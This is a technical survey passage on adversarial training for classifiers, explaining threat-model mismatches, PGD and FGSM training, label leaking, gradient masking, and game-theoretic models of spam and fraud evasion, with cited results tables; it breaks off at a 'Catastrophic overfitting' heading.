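# Adversarial training against the wrong attack: what happens when the attack a defender trains on is not the one that comes

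## Adversarial training and the ways its assumed attack can be wrong

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The defender attacks the model during training, corrects it on the attacked inputs, and repeats the process. This is the standard defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed to make a model give the wrong output. But the defender must decide in advance what an attack looks like, and the training protects the model against that attack. A real attacker may search harder than the simulated one, change other things, find different changes easy or difficult to make, or have a different goal.

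*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) describes a fraud detector that reads two features, the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. The fraudster starts with a payment of 200 dollars from an Android phone, which the detector flags, and alters the two values until the detector lets the payment through. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, places evasion at the deployment stage in its taxonomy of attacks.

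Some alterations are impossible, such as making the amount negative, and others are possible but expensive, such as using another phone. The threat model consists of the defender's assumptions about which changes are possible, how large they may be, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows. A payment's allowed set contains every altered version that the fraudster could submit in its place under the threat model. The size of this set usually depends on one number, the budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker can make or the most the attacker can spend.

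### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, δ the attacker's change and S the set of changes allowed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data D. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most for each input. In the outer part, the defender picks the parameters that make the average of these losses as small as possible.

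For images, S is usually a ball in some Lp norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an L∞ budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

No formula gives the worst change to the input of a neural network, so the inner problem needs a search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes like this:

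1. Start at a random point inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel this shows whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, return it to the nearest point inside. For an L∞ ball this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
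5. Repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained against an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the fourth step and stays there.

The outer update then treats the attacked images as ordinary training data, with their original correct labels. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and takes one step downhill, even though the worst attack itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this step if the function is smooth and the attack is exactly the worst case, because the gradient there is a valid downhill direction for the worst-case loss. Neither condition fully holds here, since common network units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima.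 Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the observation that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

The defender then computes fresh attacks against the updated model. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from adversarial retraining, where the defender attacks the data once, adds the results to the training set and trains again. Continually recomputing the attacks takes eight to ten times the computation of normal training, according to a figure the paper cites.

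### What hardening costs in accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a particular attack, so it means little unless the attack is named. The attack success rate is the share of inputs whose classification the attacker changes, and Kireev and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and an attacker then gets 450 of those 900 past it. Clean accuracy on these payments is 90%, robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack success rate is 50%.

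Adversarial training usually lowers a model's clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and that second version still got only 45.8% right under a 20-step PGD attack. More recently, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured a fall in clean accuracy from 95.09% to 84.07% for a smaller network at the same budget.

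*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known explanation, using a classification task in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One feature, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 95% of the time. A large number d of other features each have variance 1 and a mean shifted by a small amount η towards the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these noisy features is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time.

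If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, the average moves from 0.03 on the right side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of 0.06 barely affects the single strong feature, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this task, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and any with at least 96% has at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy lies in the data distribution.

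The theorem does not establish whether photographs resemble this task. Adversarial training also does not always reduce clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an early form of the method and saw the clean error of one MNIST network fall from 0.94% to 0.84%.

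### Five kinds of mismatch

The training attack is the one the defender simulates, and the deployed attack is the one the adversary runs. A mismatch is any difference between them. Five kinds of mismatch are worth distinguishing.

A defender can have the right threat model but train on an attack that is bad at finding the worst case within it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate against the seven-step PGD attack used in training, but 45.8% accurate against a 20-step version with the same perturbation budget. Training with a single-step attack can do far more harm.

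*A wrong budget.* The attacker makes the expected sort of change but more of it, or less. Hou and Liu trained one network for each of five L∞ budgets and tested every network at every budget. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
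| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

The network trained at the matching budget has the highest accuracy in every column but one, where the network trained at 8/255 is 0.2 points better. A defender who trains at 1/255 and meets 8/255 loses about 23 points compared with the network trained at the right budget, while the reverse mismatch loses between six and seven. Hou and Liu's remedy is a single network that takes ε as an extra input. It reaches 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255, but somebody has to supply the right ε when the network is used.

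The simulated attack can make the wrong kind of change. The real attacker may alter things that the simulation left alone, or spread the alterations differently, for instance by changing a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. In malware detection the two attacks can differ widely, because PGD slightly changes the numbers that a detector reads, while a malware author has to edit a program that must still run. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a detector against PGD and found that this gave no protection against MalGuise, an attack that restructures working Windows programs. Hardening against MalGuise left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD.

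*Wrong costs.* Here the defender knows which changes are possible but has their prices wrong. Suppose the defender of the fraud detector assumes that changing devices costs 300 dollars, the price of a new phone, and gives the simulated attacker a budget ε of 50 dollars. The simulated attacker then never changes the device, while a real fraudster with software that fakes the device field for a few cents changes it every time. Raising ε to 300 dollars would include the device change in training, but it would also train the model against many other changes that an attacker with 50 dollars can't afford.

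A defender can be wrong about what the attacker wants. A fraudster out for profit will spend more to get a 2,000-dollar payment through than a 200-dollar one, so a single budget ε for all payments misdescribes the threat. For this reason, some defences assume a budget that varies with the attacker's gain. An attacker might instead want to block honest customers' payments or extract private data from the model. NIST lists data extraction under a separate class of goal, and training on evasion attacks does not address it.

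### The inclusion rule

One simple fact decides when a mismatch is harmless. Write S_train(x) for the changes allowed to the training attack on input x, and S_dep(x) for those open to the deployed attack. If S_dep(x) lies inside S_train(x) for every x, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_{\mathrm{dep}}(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S_{\mathrm{train}}(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

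because the maximum over a set can only grow when the set does. The inequality needs no assumption about the model. It also converts into accuracy. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, any loss below 0.69 means a probability above one half and so a correct answer. If the average worst-case loss over some data is 0.07, then at most about one input in ten is open to any attack inside the set.

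PGD finds a loss that an attacker can reach, which is a lower bound on the worst case, but the rule requires an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, but they acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. In 2025, NIST still described most defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work. Even a bound computed on the training data covers only that data. How far it extends to new inputs depends on generalisation, which tends to be harder under attack.

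It is easy to check whether one Lp ball contains another. An L1 ball lies inside an L∞ ball of the same radius, because changes whose sizes add up to at most ε cannot include one larger than ε. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) show that neither ball contains the other exactly when the L1 radius is greater than the L∞ radius but less than d times it, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the L∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any L1 radius between 0.031 and about 96, training on one attack guarantees nothing about the other. Outside that range, one ball contains the other, so robustness to the larger ball is robustness to both, as *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out.

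The same reasoning applies to monetary costs. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender does not need to know the attacker's exact costs, only a lower bound on them. If every change costs at least as much as the defender assumed, then any attack the attacker can afford is within the range the defender trained against.

The drawback of assuming an attacker with a very large perturbation budget, ε, is lower accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which the budget is large enough to turn any input into any other. The best the model can do then is ignore its input and always give the most frequent label.

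The rule does not cover deployed attacks outside the trained set, and robustness may or may not transfer to them. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that hardening a botnet detector on infeasible PGD examples protected it well against feasible attacks, but the same approach did little or nothing for malware detection. Early reports on images conflict. Mądry and colleagues saw considerable resistance to L2 attacks in their L∞-trained MNIST network, but Croce and Hein, drawing on several later studies, wrote that L∞-trained models were no more robust than normal ones to small changes measured in other norms.

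### The linear case

For a linear classifier the worst case has an exact formula, so the effect of a wrong norm is visible without any search. The classifier computes a score w·x + b from weights w and decides by its sign. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, and the most that an attacker with budget ε can take off it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_*$$

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, defined as the largest value of |w·δ| over all changes of size at most 1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) sets out the pairs that matter here: L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself.

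The pairs make sense from the attacker's side. Under an L∞ budget every feature can move by ε, so the attacker moves all of them against their weights and gains ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under an L1 budget the total movement is ε, and the best use of it is to spend everything on the feature with the largest weight. (If several weights tie for largest, any split among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.)

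Take ε = 0.2 and two classifiers with four weights each. The largest possible losses of score are:

| Weights | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Which of the two classifiers is more robust depends on the attack. Suppose both give an input a score of 0.5. An L∞ attacker can flip the even-weighted classifier by lowering its score to −0.3, but can't flip the concentrated one. If both scores are instead 0.3, an attacker with an L1 budget can flip the concentrated classifier but not the even-weighted one. Against an L2 attacker, the two are equally robust.

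The table also shows a limit of the inclusion rule, which bounds the damage from the attack that comes but does not make the trained model a good choice against it. The L1 ball of radius 0.2 lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.2, so neither classifier loses more under L1 than under L∞. But a defender who prepares for L∞ would choose (2, 0, 0, 0) over the other classifier, and against an L1 attacker it loses twice as much as the other.

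The L∞ losses become severe with more features because many small shifts add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. An L∞ attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

The same formula shows how a defender should set the weights. Faghri and colleagues restate a result from robust optimisation that applies when a linear classifier can separate the training data. Among the classifiers that score every training point at least 1 on the correct side, the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm withstands the largest budget in a given norm. A defender preparing for L∞ attacks should therefore keep the sum of the weights small, which tends to leave a few large weights and many zeros. For L1 attacks, the defender should keep the largest weight small, which spreads the weights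 evenly. ReLU networks are linear within regions of the input space, so the same arithmetic applies to input changes small enough to stay inside one region.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the prediction on spam and malicious PDF files, where attackers prefer to change few features and L1 is the natural measure of the change. They compared linear classifiers trained to keep different norms of the weights small. The one that limited the largest weight held up best as the attacker changed more words or keywords, as the theory predicts. Their measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its weights was a less reliable guide to security. On the PDF files, one classifier resisted attack better than the standard one despite having less even weights, because the attacker could add keywords to a file but could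 not remove them without breaking it, which the measure did not account for.

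## 2004 to 2016: the first models of attackers with costs and gains

The first models of an attacker's costs and gains also came from spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with its own costs and utilities. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word separately and blocks a message if the total passes a threshold. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail.

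The threshold depends on how much the defender loses from each kind of mistake. In the experiments, a correct decision gains 1 point, a missed spam loses 1, and a blocked legitimate message loses 10, 100 or 1,000. When the loss for blocking a legitimate message is 10, the defender should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. When the loss is 1,000, it must be more than 500 times as likely.

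### Best replies

The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings a blocked message's score down to the threshold, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than they cost. Write x̂ for the cheapest version of message x that gets through, W for the cost of the changes and G for the gain from delivery. The spammer then sends

$$A(x)=\begin{cases}\hat{x} & \text{if the filter blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,\hat{x})<G\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

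Suppose a spammer gains G = 20 by getting a message past the filter, and each added word costs 1 and lowers the message's score by 0.5. A message 6 points over the threshold needs 12 words, so the spammer adds them. A message 11 points over needs 22 words, which cost more than the gain, so the spammer doesn't change it. When words differ in cost and in how much they lower the score, finding the lowest-cost set is a version of the knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard, but rounding the scores lets the spammer find a good approximation quickly.

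This spammer is utility-bounded: it attacks only when gain minus cost exceeds a chosen margin, here zero. Every delivered message brings in the same 20, so the rule amounts to a fixed budget of 20 per message. A utility-bounded attacker differs from a fixed-budget one only when some messages are worth more than others.

The filter's best reply works backwards. For each incoming message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

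$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

The improved filter then picks the decision with the higher expected utility. To compute that utility, the defender has to know how much utility the spammer loses with each change and gains from delivery, and what spam looked like before spammers disguised it. The defender also has to be right that the spammer is responding to the ordinary filter, not the improved one.

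Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a loss of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the numbers of missed spam messages were:

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends spam unchanged | 94 | not tested |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
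| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter was built as if no attacker existed, and attackers got every spam message past it by adding words. The filter built to account for attackers recovered nearly all of the loss while blocking at most one legitimate message.

### A spammer who departs from the prediction

None of these experiments gave the filter wrong values for the spammer's costs or gain. Dalvi and colleagues thought each side could roughly guess the other's parameters, and they left the case of imprecise knowledge to future work. They also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection of email, with only marginally worse results, but the mismatch there was in the email rather than in the assumptions about the spammer.

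Under these formulas, if the defender puts the gain at 20 when it is really 30, the sum leaves out every original that costs between 20 and 30 to disguise, and so understates the chance that the disguised message is spam. Overestimating the gain can also let spam through. The aware filter gives an unchanged spam message a probability of zero if the spammer could have disguised it at a profit, because a rational spammer would have done so. In the word-adding test this applies to all 387 messages that the ordinary filter caught, so a spammer who sent them unchanged would get them all past the aware filter.

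The inclusion rule gives no protection here, because Dalvi's filter is built for one predicted reply, not for a set of changes that includes making none. A weaker attacker than expected can therefore do more damage than the expected one. Running the ordinary filter alongside the aware one would fix this particular weakness, but would add the ordinary filter's one or two false alarms.

When both sides kept adapting in the word-adding test, the game never reached a stable outcome. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next. Spammers then stopped adding them, the words no longer indicated spam, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The aware filter still outperformed the ordinary one in every round.

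### The cheapest evading input

Dalvi's spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker wants the cheapest input that the classifier lets through, where the cost of input x is

$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^0|$$

Here x⁰ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the penalty for changing feature i by one unit. This is an L1 distance in which each feature has its own penalty, so the attack with the lowest total penalty on a linear classifier with continuous features again changes a single feature, now the one with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. If one feature has weight 3 and penalty 2, and another has weight 2 and penalty 1, the attacker changes the second, but a defender who assumed equal penalties would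 have guarded the first.

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find an input that gets past the filter, at a cost within any chosen fraction of the minimum, using only polynomially many queries. The problem is harder when the features are words, which are either present or absent. For this case, their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and undoes its differences from the ideal spam one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still gets through. It also tries to replace two remaining differences with one new one. When neither step works any longer, the message costs at most twice the minimum, provided that all changes cost the same.

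Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who could use 23,000 dictionary words. The attacker failed to find a first useful word in 16.3% of runs against a naive Bayes filter and 27.6% against a maximum entropy filter (another linear model). In the other runs, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise had a cost above 1.5 times the minimum. They attribute the difference between the filters to the maximum entropy filter's larger number of heavy weights, which fits the linear theory of L1 attacks. A spammer with a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word change would profit from the median disguise against the maximum entropy filter but not against naive Bayes.

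This measure of security is only as good as the defender's cost function, which leaves out the test messages an attacker sends. The median attack used 261,000 of them against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000, though the disguises became longer. Leaving out these messages makes evasion look easier than it is, while a defender who relies on keeping the filter secret makes the opposite mistake and assumes evasion is harder than it is.

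### The learner moves first

Game theory offers several ways to predict an attacker's reply, which differ in what they assume each side sees. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer studied a learner and an adversary who act at the same time, and identified conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own. Their later paper, *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), lists ways this solution can fail: the adversary may not play the equilibrium, several equilibria may exist, or the adversary may probe the model before acting. In the first two cases, the learner's result can be arbitrarily bad.

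The 2011 paper therefore has the learner commit to a model first. The sender of the mail sees it and replies, and the learner chooses the model that does best after that reply. With equal weight on all messages, the sender replaces each message x with the ẋ that minimises

$$\ell(w\cdot\dot{x})+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\dot{x}-x\|^2$$

where w holds the filter's weights, ℓ is the sender's loss from a high spam score, and ρ is the price of change. If ℓ is simply the score itself, the best reply is ẋ = x − w/ρ, which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ. A learner who thinks change is twice as expensive as it is will therefore allow for only half of the real shift. The learner must know ρ and the shape of ℓ, and must trust the sender to minimise this cost. In the experiments nobody measured ρ. Brückner and Scheffer tuned it by cross-validation on old mail.

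They trained filters on 400 messages at a time and tested them on mail that arrived later, in some collections over several years. The version with a logistic loss for the sender beat an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, 69 times and lost 6 times, counting only statistically significant differences. By the same count, it beat the Nash model 16 times and lost 14, so moving first helped little. Against a version whose sender wants only to maximise the learner's loss, it won 48 times and lost 9. Real senders want their mail delivered, and assuming that they only want to harm the learner made the filter worse. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank with more training data and nearly vanished on a collection that spanned only three months. These tests used real changes in spam, but none of the senders had seen the filters under test.

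The model's solution method also requires a convex loss for the sender, a mathematical convenience that guarantees a single best reply. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, 2025) proposes a game for predicting numbers that drops the assumptions of convexity and a unique reply.

### Uncertainty about the attacker's costs

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's costs exactly may still have some idea of them. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) lets the defender put a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the attacker's goal, and shows when the resulting game has a unique equilibrium.

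In the fraud example, the defender might think it equally likely that changing the device costs 300 dollars or a few cents. The defender would then choose the detector with the lowest expected loss over both kinds of fraudster, assuming each responds in the way that is best for them. This reduces the harm from wrongly assuming 300 dollars, but the defender still has to make assumptions. If the defender gives the cheap method a probability of zero, the detector is as exposed as before. A low average loss can also hide a heavy loss to one kind of fraudster, which a worst-case defence would limit, though with a higher average loss.

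The approach was also hard to use. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) reports that earlier results on whether an equilibrium exists and is unique covered only quadratic costs, and that the difficulty of computation had limited applications. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) models uncertainty about the attacker in classification and tests its method on a card-fraud game built from real transaction data.

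### Strategic classification

People who are not attackers also change their features when those features affect a decision about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school. Parents can buy books to get their child admitted, even if nobody reads them. In the model, acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person changes features exactly when this secures acceptance at a cost below 2. The classifier's designer knows the cost function, has labelled examples, and wants each decision to be correct for the person's original features. Everyone else can see the classifier.

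Suppose admission is worth 2,000 dollars to a family, a book costs 20 dollars, and the school wants to admit families that started with more than 100 books. It should require 200 books. A family with 101 will spend 1,980 dollars to reach 200, but a family with 100 would have to spend 2,000 and gain nothing, so the school admits exactly the families it wants. If books actually cost 10 dollars, every family with at least one book gets in. If they cost 40 dollars, qualifying isn't worth the price for families with 101 to 150 books, and the school turns them away. Misjudging what admission is worth has the same effect as misjudging the price of books.

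The solution is this simple when the cost is *separable*, meaning that it equals the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. The designer then only needs to find the best threshold on a single number. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also treats the search for a global optimum as intractable.

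Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave the learner a wrong cost function, which the spam experiments of 2004 and 2011 had not done. They used 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The costs stood for revenue that a spammer loses by changing a review, for instance by removing a link. The learner's costs were a randomly distorted copy of the true ones, at an angle of about 23 degrees to them in one set of tests, and lacked a squared-distance term that the true costs included. The method still beat a standard SVM, even when spammers changed their reviews only slightly. This is encouraging for cases where the cost function is moderately wrong, but Hardt and colleagues also invented the true costs and call the values "rather arbitrary". Theorems on how much damage a wrong cost estimate can do appeared from 2023 on.

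### From costs to distances

In their 2011 prediction game, Brückner and Scheffer had already replaced the cost of changing a message with a fixed limit on how far each message could move. They did this for a sender who wants only to maximise the learner's loss, which turned the learner's task into the min-max problem of adversarial training. They present the two forms as equivalent. A suitable limit does reproduce the effect of a cost for any one message, but the right limit varies between messages, because a sender who bears a cost stops when further change would add more to that cost than to the learner's loss.

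The fixed limit suited images, where changing a pixel has no obvious cost and a misread test photograph earns the attacker no known amount. Researchers needed some assurance that the altered picture still showed the same thing, and a small Lp distance offered a rough one. The limit also suited neural networks. Earlier methods found exact or nearly exact replies because their classifiers were linear or their costs had a special form, and neither holds for a deep network attacked through its pixels. PGD needs only a gradient and a set that is easy to project onto, such as an Lp ball. However, this approach left the attacker's gain out of the model, and most work on adversarial training continued to omit it until researchers brought costs back for tabular data in 2022.

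## 2014 to 2020: training on a weak attack search and meeting a stronger one

Once researchers had settled on allowing any change within a small ball around each image, they still had to search that ball for the worst change, and repeat the search as the model changed. The search that needs the least computation takes a single gradient step. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups trained networks with this one-step search, and many of those networks resisted one-step attacks but failed against an attacker who searched the same ball more thoroughly.

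### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step attack in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear two-class classifier with an L∞ budget, this is the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, because designers build them from near-linear units to make them easy to train, so one step should come close to the worst change for them too.

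Training on FGSM images seemed to work. Training an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size only cut it to 86.2%.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its one-step attack pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, training raised accuracy on attacked images from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point.

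Kurakin and colleagues then ran the same attack in many small steps. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network got 1.5% of examples right, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. On an iterated FGSM attack it did slightly worse than the ordinary network, getting 23.2% right compared with 25.9%. They also tried training on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

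Researchers who tested only with FGSM missed this weakness. Mądry and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the true robust accuracy must have been far lower.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM, it was more accurate on attacked ImageNet pictures (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%).

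They call the cause "label leaking." FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its one step leaves a simple, predictable pattern in the image. A network that sees enough of these patterns can learn to read the label from them. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it did not.

Label leaking disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label and with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied, so Kurakin and colleagues advised against measuring robustness with FGSM. The effect had gone unnoticed in the 2014 MNIST network, where only 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked. Label leaking can't be the whole problem, though, because the network trained on the least-likely-class attack showed no sign of it and still failed against iterative attacks.

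### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a second problem. One-step training can reach a near-zero loss in two ways. The network may have a low loss everywhere in the ball, which is what the defender wants. Or there may be gradient masking, where the loss curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, so the one-step attack finds nothing even though damaging changes exist.

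Suppose a pixel can move by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 0.1 at the original value, rises slightly just above it and returns to 0.1 at +8, but it reaches 3 at −8. The slope at the original value is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel to +8 and the training loss stays at 0.1, while an attacker who tries −8 gets a loss of 3.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the hardened ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. On this network, the one-step attack reached on average 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary network of the same design. The hardened network had larger gradients than the ordinary one, so its loss was not simply flat around the images.

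The one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6% on this network. The same attack computed on a different, undefended network and then transferred caused 36.3%, so the one-step attack worked better without access to the hardened network than with it. Taking two gradient steps raised the error to 58.3%. Replacing the first of those steps with one in a random direction raised it to 64.8%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse first direction than a random one.

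Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way scored over 90% against the randomised attack but only 18.0% against a 20-step PGD attack.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model in training cannot distort. For one large ImageNet network, this lowered the worst error under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Iterative or randomised attacks by attackers with full access to the model still succeeded about as often as before, so the method mainly helps against attackers who can't see the model.

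### PGD and the claim to cover all gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues put the two kinds of training side by side. For their larger CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained network has the best score in the table against FGSM and the worst against PGD. Its average loss on attacked training images was 0.0056. If FGSM had found the worst case, the inclusion rule would imply that fewer than 1% of those images were open to attack. The rule doesn't apply because the losses FGSM found were far below the worst case.

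Training on a stronger attack can also require a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD, the networks sometimes gave the same answer to every image, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images.

Mądry and colleagues also base their case for PGD on the similar losses it reached from random restarts. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks, which climb the same loss surface, will not find much higher maxima. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They compare this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power rather than every conceivable one.

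An attack with a different loss function supported the conjecture. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy against it, one point higher than against the 20-step PGD attack. But extra search still lowered the MNIST network's accuracy, from 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point to 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

The argument covers attackers who stay inside the allowed set used in training and who search it with gradients. It doesn't cover larger budgets or other kinds of change, and it gives little assurance where gradients are misleading. Mądry and colleagues found such a case when they attacked their MNIST network under the L2 norm. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, but an attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much weaker than PGD's results suggested.

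### Catastrophic overfitting

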